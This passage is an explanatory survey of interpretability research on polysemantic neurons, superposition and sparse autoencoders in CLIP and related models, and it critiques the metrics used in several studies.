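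One neuron in CLIP responded to pictures of spiders, images of the printed word "spider" and the superhero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Goh and colleagues compared it with a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. They described CLIP's neurons as extreme examples of "multi-faceted neurons", an older term for neurons that respond to several distinct cases. A neuron for shops, for instance, might respond to both a shopfront and shelves of groceries. The cases differ more in CLIP, because a spider, a word and a man in a red costume share little besides a theme.

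We call a neuron that responds to several kinds of input multi-faceted if we can see a theme connecting them, and polysemantic if we can't. Someone who had never heard of Spider-Man would report that the Spider-Man neuron responds to spiders and to men in red costumes, and would have no reason to think the two were related. Goh and colleagues found most of the neurons in RN50x4 readily interpretable, but their knowledge of the culture that produced CLIP's captions may have helped them see the themes.

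Some of the links they found are associations rather than shared meanings. An "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America, and a "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, presumably because these things occurred together in the training data. In the toy calculation with horses and saddles, it was better to place features that occur together along the same direction, so this kind of sharing can arise even when there are enough neurons. It can still cause errors. A "finance" neuron responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and Goh and colleagues could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by using such text to activate the neuron.

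Goh and colleagues also looked for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP and couldn't find one, although the model often recognised that a photograph came from the city, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. San Francisco also didn't seem to break down into units for "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction or in some more complicated structure. Even a complete list of labelled neurons would leave out such a feature. The missing neuron isn't evidence of superposition, because a direction that runs across many neurons can still be perpendicular to every other feature's direction.

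### Following a neuron to the output

Top images show what activates a neuron but not what effect the neuron has. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt instead described each neuron, meaning a hidden MLP unit, by what it adds to the final embedding. They worked mainly with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a Base-sized transformer with 32-pixel patches.

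Two simpler methods had failed. A neuron can write directly into the class token, which becomes the embedding, but in CLIP these direct contributions from MLP layers hardly change from image to image. One can also switch a neuron off and see how the output changes, but many neurons represent the same concept, and the others make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured an intermediate route, in which the neuron writes into the residual stream at some position in the image, and later attention heads copy what it wrote into the class token. They call the total along this route the second-order effect. In slightly simplified notation, the effect of neuron n on image I is

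$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{h} c_h(I)\,P\,W_h\,w_n, \qquad c_h(I) = \sum_i a_{h,i}(I)\,p_{n,i}(I)$$

Here $p_{n,i}$ is the neuron's activation at position i, and $w_n$ is the vector the neuron writes there per unit of activation. The index h ranges over all attention heads in later layers. Head h gives position i the attention weight $a_{h,i}$ and transforms what it copies with the matrix $W_h$. P is CLIP's final linear map.

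Suppose the neuron has activation 3 on one patch and 0 everywhere else. If one later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.2 and another gives it 0.05, the neuron adds 0.6 times the first head's vector $PW_1w_n$ and 0.15 times the second head's vector. A different image changes the two multipliers but not the two vectors, which depend only on the trained weights.

To find out how much these second-order effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 images and measured accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10 of the 12. In layer 9, it fell to 29.6% when they averaged out the second-order effects, but only to 52.3% when they switched off the neurons' activations in the ordinary way, because other parts of the network compensated.

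Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of the images. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers kept a neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest, but fell considerably when they averaged out its effect on the top 100 images and kept the rest. A layer has 3,072 neurons, so at most about 60 have a significant effect on an average image. Effects this sparse suggest that the toy models' assumption of rarely active features may be reasonable for CLIP's later layers, although a neuron's effect is not the same thing as a feature.

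The effects of a single neuron also lay roughly along one line in the embedding space. The best single direction explained 48.2% of their variance, compared with 11.0% for the neuron's total influence, measured by switching it off. Keeping only this direction for every neuron barely lowered ImageNet accuracy. But about half of the variance lies outside those directions, and tasks other than naming the main object might depend on it.

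### From directions to words

Images and captions share an embedding space, so a neuron's direction can be compared with text vectors. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. They chose the texts using orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks one text at a time from a large pool and readjusts the weights after each choice. One pool held the 30,000 most common English words, and another held about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for the ImageNet classes. The table shows texts with positive weights for four neurons in layer 9.

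| Neuron | Image descriptions | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | falling snowflakes; a person in extreme weather; a holiday service | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 391 | a wooden sled; a wooden cutting board; beach accessories | woodworking, cedar, heirloom |
| 2137 | a lime garnish; candies in glass containers; a melting popsicle | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | a stretch limousine; a pinstripe suit; a celebrity endorsing a brand; a bullmastiff's neck folds | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

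Neuron 4 is plainly about winter and neuron 391 mostly about wood. Neuron 2914, which is associated with both yachts and cabriolets, is the kind the researchers cite as polysemantic. In their abstract, they claim that every neuron corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated. When discussing these examples, they say only that some neurons do, and they give no count.

The lists are imperfect evidence of sharing. Four texts describe a neuron's direction only roughly, and Gandelsman and colleagues needed 128 per neuron to approach the original accuracy. ViT-B/32's embeddings have 512 dimensions. If the text vectors pointed in all directions, 128 texts chosen from 30,000 could closely approximate even a random direction, and the resulting list would look polysemantic. CLIP's text vectors are bunched together, so they would fit a random direction less well, but a list of unrelated words may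 still come from the fitting procedure. Comparing the lists for real neurons with lists for random directions would help show how often this happens.

The researchers also tested the lists without relying on people's opinions of them, by checking whether they could be used to predict CLIP's mistakes. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they chose the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the two apart and collected the words that these neurons link to "deer". A language model then wrote scenes containing a dog and some of these words, and an image generator turned the scenes into pictures. After the researchers removed pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog, CLIP mistook the dog for a deer in an average of 22.7 out of 100 pictures. The figure was 0.3 with words from 100 random neurons, and 3.3 with the words whose text vectors best matched the difference between the classes.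 The gains for the other four pairs were smaller, and CLIP mistook ships for trucks in only 5.7 out of 100 pictures.

The neuron descriptions therefore contain information about CLIP's behaviour that text similarity alone misses. The experiment doesn't show that the shared concepts are unrelated, because the procedure filtered out only synonyms of the target class. A word might still suggest "deer" because the thing it names often appears in photographs with deer.

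Whether neurons in SigLIP behave the same way is an open question. SigLIP has no class token, so anyone repeating the study on it would have to trace each neuron's contribution through the pooling layer it uses instead. The method also leaves out a neuron's effects on where later heads attend and on the activity of other neurons.

### Sixteen features and 24,576 units

Real photographs contain so many features that it's hard to say which one a neuron responds to. Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni had this problem with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so they generated 500 images of their own for *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025). Each image contains one to five simple objects, and each object has one of five shapes, one of six colours and one of five positions, which makes 16 features in total. They studied the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14.

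For each unit, Aravindan and colleagues took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features appeared in them. They divided each count by the total to get the unit's affinity for that feature, so the 16 affinities add up to 1. For example, if each image contains one object, the total is 90, because each object has a shape, a colour and a position. If 24 of the objects are red, the unit's affinity for red is 24/90, or about 0.27.

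The entropy of the affinities, $-\sum_f a_f \log a_f$, measures how evenly they are spread. Its maximum is log 16 (2.77 with natural logarithms), and it falls when a few features dominate. The researchers looked more closely at units with low entropy, which introduces its own selection effects. One unit in block 16 responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Another, in block 18, responded most to pink and black shapes, and a third, in block 22, responded most to circles, pentagons and the middle position. Maps of the first unit's activity across the image patches were bright for images with circles or squares and dark for one with only a triangle.

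These preferences show that a unit can respond to more than one of the 16 features. Aravindan and colleagues took them as proof of superposition, but their study measured neither the overlap of the feature directions nor how well a decoder could recover the features. The perpendicular pair rotated by 45 degrees would pass the same test.

The paper also seems to have analysed the numbers that the MLPs add to the residual stream, not the encoder's hidden neurons. It describes each MLP as having two layers of 1,024 neurons and analyses the output layer, which gives 24 × 1,024 = 24,576 units. But each MLP in ViT-L/14 has 4,096 hidden neurons, or 98,304 across the encoder, and only its output is 1,024 numbers wide.

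Each MLP output is a weighted sum of all 4,096 hidden neurons, so it can respond to both circles and squares even if separate hidden neurons detect them. The outputs also lack the hidden layer's privileged basis. They can be strongly negative, so the top 30 images show only one end of each output's range. Mixed responses in the MLP outputs therefore don't show whether CLIP's hidden neurons also have mixed responses.

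### A score that cannot detect sharing

Aravindan and colleagues went on to ask whether features that share units are harder to tell apart in the final embedding. They took the 1,000 units with the lowest entropy and gave each pair of features a superposition score:

$$S(f_1,f_2) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1} + a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16} a^{(i)}_{f_j}}$$

where $a^{(i)}_f$ is the affinity of unit i for feature f. Since the affinities of each unit add up to 1, the denominator is always 1 and the formula reduces to

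$$S(f_1,f_2) = A(f_1) + A(f_2), \qquad A(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} a^{(i)}_f$$

A pair's score is the first feature's total affinity plus the second's, so it doesn't depend on whether the two features drive the same units. An example with two units shows this.

| Arrangement | Unit 1 (red, square) | Unit 2 (red, square) | S | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
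| One shared unit | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

S is 1 in both arrangements, even though red and square have separate units in the first and share one in the second. (The value 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple. No affinity in the actual dataset can exceed 1/3, because every object contributes a shape, a colour and a position.) The last column shows the product of the two affinities within each unit, summed over units, and this differs between the two arrangements. Such a measure would still need a baseline, because units with no preferences have small positive affinities for everything.

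S would vary between pairs even if no unit preferred any feature. There are six colours but only five shapes and five positions, so each colour appears less often than each shape or position. If all 1,000 units responded to the images at random, each colour would have a total affinity of about 1,000/18 = 56, and each shape or position about 1,000/15 = 67. Two colours would then score about 111 and two shapes about 133. If CLIP's embeddings also separate colours more widely than shapes, a high S would go with a small distance between features even without any sharing.

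Aravindan and colleagues report a relation in this direction. For each feature, they computed a centroid, the average embedding of its images. Feature pairs with a higher S tended to have closer centroids and more images that lay nearest to the wrong feature's centroid. They call the correlation weak and say it needs further investigation, but in their conclusion they call superposition a key bottleneck for combining objects with attributes.

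Even the weak correlation is based on less data than 120 pairs would normally provide. The 16 features form 120 pairs, but S is calculated from only 16 totals, each used in 15 pairs. In 85 pairs, the two features are of different kinds, such as red and square. A red square has both features, so it is unclear which centroid would be the wrong one. The study gives no usable estimate of how neuron sharing affects the embedding, but researchers could get one from its images and affinities by using a different score and activations from the hidden layer.

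### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

All these studies rely on someone's judgement that two things are unrelated. The best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. One of its neurons responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes this description from an earlier paper as its example of polysemanticity. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that researchers suspected superposition caused such neurons, which became a serious obstacle to explaining the network one neuron at a time.

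Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 paper that made this neuron famous, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" on 15 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Cammarata looked again at the old grid of images for a single thing they might have in common, and concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle both taper to a point.

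Cammarata's evidence includes images beyond the original cats and cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. A Hindustan Times article adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases matter more than the original grid because the V-shape description makes predictions about them that "cats and cars" does not. They don't show whether a cat's face activates the neuron more strongly than an equally pointed flame, which would mean that part of the response is specific to cats. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common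 feature.

Cammarata's general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins with one meaning and acquires related ones during training. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last meanings look unrelated without the middle one. Another neuron responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, which seemed unrelated until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

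He also reports two audits of language models. In 2023 he led OpenAI's automated labelling project, which interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

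Sampling error is a minor concern, since a share of 70% in a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The share depends much more on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata's category includes neurons with small related offshoots, and he proposes treating a neuron with two or three grouped meanings as a single unit. A pole is presumably one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. If so, a neuron that responds positively to one thing and negatively to something unrelated could count as two clean poles. The rise from 1.7% to 90% also reflects a different model, better tools and a different criterion, and thezvi warns against reading it as a like-for-like improvement.

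Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's criterion for a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". In the Hindustan Times, he adds that explaining part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

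Even if every audited neuron had one clear meaning, the layer could still be in superposition, because it could represent further features through combinations of neurons, as CLIP may do for San Francisco. Cammarata's results are better evidence about why meanings share a neuron. On his account, meanings that share a neuron would tend to be related. Incidental polysemanticity, which arises from collisions at random initialisation, would produce unrelated pairs, and his audit suggests that such pairs are rare in the language models he examined.

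### Shared words mistaken for shared concepts

A more specific common cause, measured in language models, is a shared word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about lenders and in sentences about rivers may simply be responding to the word, but a standard measure counts two unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested this explanation in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* on nine text-only models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters.

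They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither, using 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct senses. For each sentence they recorded the hidden MLP neurons at the word in question and calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations. In all nine models, pairs with the same word in different senses were more similar than pairs of synonyms. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the averages were 0.117 and 0.076. To put such gaps on a common scale, Ait Hou and Hwa define

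$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\text{same word, different meaning} - \text{different word, same meaning}}{\text{both the same} - \text{both different}}$$

where each term is an average similarity. The ratio is positive when a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning, and it was 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

Part of this effect exists before any MLP has run. GPT-2's input vectors, which are the same for "bank" in every sentence, have a ratio of 0.71. The first layer raises the ratio slightly and later layers lower it, which looks like the network gradually resolving which sense applies. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that responding to a word before resolving its meaning may be useful, but they argue that researchers shouldn't count it as evidence of superposition.

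The size of the resulting error is uncertain. A standard measure flagged some GPT-2 neurons as polysemantic, but among inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs that activated these neurons shared a word. Correcting the measure for neurons that reliably detect particular words reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across all layers. The researchers call this correction conservative, and they don't dispute that genuine superposition exists.

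They found a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders, where 18–36% of the latents active for an ambiguous word failed to distinguish its senses. Not all of these latents can be word detectors. Their example latent fails to distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", but it is active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it will respond to both senses of almost any ambiguous word.

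### Whether these explanations apply to CLIP

Neither Cammarata nor Ait Hou and Hwa tested a contrastive encoder. Cammarata's examples come from an image classifier and language models, and Ait Hou and Hwa's come only from language models. Both explanations are still plausible for CLIP, and neuron 2914 shows how they might work. Limousines, yachts, cabriolets, pinstripe suits and celebrities all suggest wealth. "Cirrus" fits too, since it is also the name of a private aircraft maker, but the bullmastiff's neck folds do not. Similarly, "cosmopolitan" fits with a lime garnish in neuron 2137 because it is the name of a cocktail.

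People who look for a theme after seeing a list often find one, so this rereading needs a test that could prove it wrong. One could write down "wealth" as the description and then ask someone else to choose two new sets of photographs. The first would fit the theme without repeating the objects, such as photographs of jewellery and private jets. The second would repeat the objects without the theme, such as photographs of fishing boats and delivery vans. A neuron for wealth should respond more to the first set, while a neuron that merely combines boats and cars should respond more to the second.

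Words with more than one meaning could affect CLIP's text encoder much as they affect a language model. They might also affect the image encoder, because the contrastive loss pulls each image's embedding towards that of its caption. Photographs of bats in a cave and of baseball bats have little in common, but both come with captions that contain "bat". If the text encoder represents the two senses of the word in a partly similar way, training would pull both kinds of photograph slightly in the same direction.

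To test this, one could check whether the neurons active for bats (the animals) overlap more with those active for baseball bats than with those active for hockey sticks. If the same pattern held across many ambiguous words and matched controls, it would suggest that training on captions had caused images of a word's different meanings to activate more of the same neurons. Repeating the comparison in an encoder trained on images alone would show how much of the extra overlap comes from a resemblance between the objects themselves.

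## Evidence from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders analyse a whole layer at once instead of one neuron at a time. They rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and researchers treat these directions as estimates of the layer's features. On CLIP, the images that activate one such direction usually have more in common than those that activate one of the layer's own coordinates, but part of that difference comes from how researchers have scored it.

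### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained them on CLIP, SigLIP and two other image encoders. For an activation vector v with d numbers, the computation is

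$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\top (v-b)\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}^\top z + b$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from v and calculates one number for each latent. The function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by that latent's direction, adds up the results and adds b back. Training reduces the squared difference between v and its reconstruction $\hat v$. The number of latents is d times an expansion factor, which ranged from 1 to 64 in this study.

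Without a limit on activity, the autoencoder could copy v using as many latents as v has dimensions. The simplest limit is a ReLU combined with a penalty λ on the sum of the latents' activations, but the penalty also shrinks the activations that the autoencoder needs. A TopK rule avoids this by keeping the K largest values for each image and setting the rest to zero.

Pach and colleagues used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch. With K = 20 and batches of 4,096 vectors, it keeps the 81,920 largest values, so an image of a crowded street can use more latents than one of a plain wall. After training, a fixed threshold for each latent replaces this limit, so the result for one image doesn't depend on the others.

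### One neuron and three latents

Suppose a layer has four neurons and an autoencoder has learned three latents with these decoder weights:

| Latent | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

A photograph of a dog in the snow produces the activations (1.8, 1.6, 0, 0.8), which is twice the dog direction plus the snow direction. Let b = 0 and K = 2, and let the encoder start with the same weights as the decoder. The dot products are then 2.36 for dog, 1.08 for bus and 1.72 for snow. The picture contains no bus, and the bus latent gets a positive value only because it shares neuron 1 with the other two. TopK keeps the two largest values and sets the bus value to zero. The decoder produces 2.36 × dog + 1.72 × snow = (2.45, 1.89, 0, 1.38), with a squared error of 0.83.

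Training can remove this error by changing only the encoder. If the encoder computes the "dog" latent as 1.25 times neuron 2, and the "bus" and "snow" latents as 1.25 times neurons 3 and 4, the latents become 2, 0 and 1 and the reconstruction is exact. The decoder weights are the usual estimate of a feature's direction because they describe how the layer represents the feature, whereas the encoder weights describe how to detect it.

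Neuron 1 equals 0.6 × (dog + bus + snow), so its top images would be a mixture of all three. Its column in the table separates the three features. The same table for a real layer would show which features share which neurons, provided the latents correspond to features the encoder uses.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each latent matches one feature in the encoder. If saddles nearly always appear on horses, a single "horse with saddle" latent uses one fewer of the K latents that can be active per input, even if the encoder represents the two separately. If the autoencoder has spare latents, it may split "dog" into several breeds. Training also produces a full set of latents for any layer, so having thousands of them is not evidence of superposition.

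### The monosemanticity score

To avoid judging thousands of latents by eye, Pach and colleagues devised a score for how similar a unit's activating images are. They rescale the activations of unit k so that its lowest value over all probe images is 0 and its highest is 1. Write $\tilde a_n$ for the rescaled activation on image n, and $s_{nm}$ for the cosine similarity that a separate image encoder gives to images n and m. The score is

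$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

This is the average similarity between pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's activations on the two images. Suppose the activations are 1 and 0.5 for two koalas, 0.2 for a bus and 0 for a plate. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the bus, the weighted average is 0.43/0.8, or about 0.54.

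Pach and colleagues based the score on image similarities from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions. They asked 71 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to compare two sets of 16 top images and choose the set whose images looked more similar and focused on one thing. Each of the 1,000 comparisons received three answers, and the majority answer matched the score in 82.8% of comparisons. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The study included large and small score differences in similar numbers, so agreement would be lower for pairs picked at random, which usually have closer scores.

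### Why the original coordinates score so low

In every CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues tested, the best original "neuron" scored 0.01. When the sparse autoencoder had only as many latents as the layer had dimensions, its best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86. In the last layer, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original neurons.

These neurons are coordinates of the class token in the residual stream or of the final embedding, not hidden units of CLIP's MLPs. The loss and the architecture give little reason for any single one of these coordinates to have a meaning. The comparison therefore shows that latents are more coherent than largely arbitrary axes, but not how they compare with hidden neurons.

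The score also penalises any unit that is rarely at its minimum. If ten of 1,000 images show koalas, and similarity is 0.7 between koalas and 0.01 for every other pair, a latent with value 1 on the koalas and 0 elsewhere scores 0.7. A coordinate with value 1 on the koalas, 0 on one other image and 0.5 on the remaining 989 separates koalas from everything else just as well. But it scores only 0.0102, because just 45 of the nearly 500,000 pairs are koala pairs.

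The appendix to an earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a mean score of 0.0135 for the original coordinates in all five layers, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Such uniform values suggest that the score was simply the average similarity of all image pairs, in which case it wouldn't distinguish coherent coordinates from incoherent ones.

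A fairer test would threshold each coordinate so that it is active on as few images as a typical latent, which is about 2.6% of images for 768 latents with K = 20. Hidden neurons after GELU might need less adjustment because GELU compresses negative inputs to values near zero.

### The encoder that supplies the similarities

The appendix reports that replacing DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model raises the original coordinates' average score from 0.0135 to 0.48, because CLIP gives most pairs of images a fairly high similarity. For the last layer and an autoencoder with four times as many latents as dimensions, the latents' mean score rises from 0.23 to 0.62. The latents score higher than the coordinates with both encoders, but their average is 17 times that of the coordinates with DINOv2 and only 1.3 times with CLIP. A score of 0.5 is therefore high when measured with DINOv2 but ordinary with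 CLIP.

The choice of encoder also determines what counts as one concept. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so its embeddings of the images that activate CLIP's Spider-Man neuron may have little similarity, and a latent that responds to the same range of images could get a low score. CLIP's embeddings of these images might be more similar because their captions share a word. But using CLIP to evaluate CLIP is partly circular, since two images then count as related if CLIP has learned to represent them alike.

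The user study doesn't show which encoder is better, because scores from the two encoders agreed with the human majority about equally often. The question was also about how similar the images looked, so it favoured visual resemblance over a shared theme. A low score may mean that a unit combines unrelated features, or that it represents one abstract feature that varies in appearance.

### A direct comparison of neurons and latents

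Another approach is to show a rater the same number of images for each unit. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 latents. They used an image generator to make four images that strongly activated each unit, and GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the four shared a concept. The average rating was 2.24 for the neurons and 2.90 for the latents, and 28% of the neurons and 74% of the latents received a 3 or 4.

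The gap of 46 percentage points is far larger than the sampling error of about 12 points for two groups of 100. But the model was DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that also learns without captions, so the result is not direct evidence about CLIP or SigLIP. The latents came from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, trained on one intermediate layer.

No person rated the images in this pilot. Elsewhere in the study, four people and GPT-5.4 rated pictures that the same method had generated for 100 latents. GPT-5.4's average was again 2.90, close to the human average of 2.88, but the individual human averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, so the proportion of "clear" neurons could depend heavily on the rater, even if most raters prefer the latents.

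### The effect of width and sparsity

The researcher chooses how many latents an autoencoder has and how many may be active at once. The table gives results for CLIP's final 768-dimensional embedding, using similarities from DINOv2. The last column is $R^2$, the share of the embeddings' variance that the autoencoder reconstructs.

| Latents | K | Mean score | Best score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
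| 768 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 768 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 768 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 75% |
| 3,072 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74% |
| 12,288 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 78% |
| 49,152 | 20 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78% |

(The appendix labels the autoencoders in the first three rows as 16 times wider than the embedding. The values for K = 20 match those it gives elsewhere for 768 latents, so the label appears to be a mistake.)

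Stricter sparsity raises the mean coherence score but leaves out more of the embedding. With K = 1, the autoencoder in effect sorts images into 768 groups of similar images, which gives it the highest mean score in the table. But it leaves 69% of the variance unexplained, so judging autoencoders by coherence alone would favor the one that captures the least of CLIP's embedding.

As the autoencoder gets wider, the mean score rises until around 3,000 latents and then falls, although the number of latents above any given score keeps rising. The best score of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because the images that activate such a latent must be almost identical. A latent can reach this score most easily by responding only to two near-duplicates.

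Wide autoencoders could also contain many copies of the same latent. To check this, Pach and colleagues took an autoencoder with 12,288 latents and compared the top 16 training images of every pair. About 16,000 of the 75 million pairs had an image in common, and the shared images made up more than half of the combined set in only 20 pairs. If each latent's top images had been picked at random from ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, about 15,000 pairs would have overlapped. Exact copies therefore seem rare. The test can't rule out latents with similar meanings, since two latents for dogs could easily have different top images.

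### Hierarchical autoencoders

An autoencoder with a fixed number K of active latents represents every image at the same level of detail. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) instead uses a Matryoshka autoencoder. During training, it reconstructs each embedding several times, with 2, 4, 8 and more active latents, and the loss is the sum of the errors. The few most active latents therefore have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and the others add detail. After training, the autoencoder can use every latent with a positive value.

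Pach and colleagues use the same name for a different arrangement. Their autoencoders put the latents in a fixed order, and the first 6%, the first 19%, the first 44% and the full set must each reconstruct the activations on their own. In the last layer of CLIP, with 768 latents, this raised the best monosemanticity score from 0.57 to 0.82 and lowered $R^2$ from 70% to 67%. In SigLIP, the best latent scored 0.83 with the same method.

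To test whether the order runs from general to specific, they trained one of these autoencoders on photographs of plants and animals whose places in the tree of life are known. For each latent, they calculated the depth in the tree of the most recent common ancestor of the species in its top images. The average depths for the five groups, from first to last, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later latents were somewhat more specific, but the progression was uneven.

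Zaigrajew and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the final embeddings of two CLIP models, ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16. One version with eight latents per embedding dimension left only 0.7% of the variance unexplained, with 83% of its latents inactive. The other 17% amount to about 1.4 active latents per embedding dimension. Any 768-dimensional vector can be rebuilt exactly from 768 independent directions, so an autoencoder that uses over 1,000 at once could be this accurate without having found CLIP's features.

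"Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders" reports more than 120 concepts in CLIP, identified by comparing the directions of the autoencoders' latents with text embeddings from a fixed vocabulary. This count covers only the latents that matched a word and passed the paper's checks, so it is not an estimate of how many features CLIP has. Even the smallest autoencoder in the paper has 4,096 latents.

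The reported cosine similarity between latent directions, averaged over all pairs, is about 0.002. Positive and negative values cancel in this average, so it can be near zero even when the directions aren't perpendicular. The root mean square would be a better measure of interference. For 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that it is at least 0.034, and comparing the measured value with this minimum would show how efficiently the latents fill the space.

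### Turning superposition into one number

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use latents to estimate how many features a layer represents per neuron. They add up each latent's activation over all probe inputs and divide by the total for all latents. The result $p_i$ is latent i's share of the activity. The effective number of features F is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing by the number of neurons N gives the measure of superposition:

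$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

F is 100 if 100 latents are equally active, but close to 1 if one of them accounts for nearly all the activity. When ψ is above 1, the layer has more effective features than neurons, which Bereska and colleagues interpret as superposition.

The three colours that share two neurons make a useful test. Suppose an autoencoder has found their directions correctly.

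| Latents | Shares of activity | F | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue, equally active | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Blue a tenth as active as the others | 10/21, 10/21, 1/21 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| Green and blue each a tenth as active as red | 10/12, 1/12, 1/12 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Equally active colours, with red split into light and dark | 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.78 | 1.89 |

The first result, 1.5, equals the packing degree of the three colours with a ReLU readout. The second and third rows use the same directions, but ψ falls, and in the third it drops below 1 although three features still share two dimensions. F is better understood as a measure of variety that gives less weight to rare features. Bereska and colleagues describe it as the minimum number of neurons needed to represent the features without interference, but this can't be literally true here, since three perpendicular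 directions need three dimensions however rare the colours are.

Like the packing degree, ψ doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If the autoencoder finds two perpendicular features, their ψ is 1 whether each has its own neuron or both are rotated by 45 degrees and so share two neurons. ψ can therefore distinguish an encoder with more features than neurons from one whose features only share neurons.

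### Tests on small networks

Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values of ψ from the models' weights, where the features are known, and estimated ψ separately from autoencoders with 40 latents. The correlation between the two was 0.94, which shows that the method can rank toy models by superposition. The estimates could still be consistently too high or too low, and the paper recommends comparing values between networks rather than treating F as a literal count.

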